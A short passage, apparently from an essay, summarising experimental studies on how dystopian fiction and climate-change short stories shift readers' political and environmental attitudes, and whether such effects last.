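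Experiments give firmer evidence, though about other stories. In three experiments, the political scientists Calvert Jones and Celia Paris (2018) found that dystopian fiction such as *The Hunger Games* made participants more willing to justify radical political action, including violence, than people who had not seen it. It did not lower their trust in government, although critics of the genre usually expect it to. In *The Hunger Games*, teenagers take up arms against a tyranny, so a thriller about a researcher who checks facts might well have a different effect.

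Matthew Schneider-Mayerson and colleagues (2020) tested short stories about climate change on American readers. Immediately after reading, the readers' beliefs and attitudes had shifted slightly towards greater concern. A month later, the researchers could no longer detect the difference. A novel takes longer to read than a short story and might have a more lasting effect, but how gripping readers find it doesn't show whether it does.
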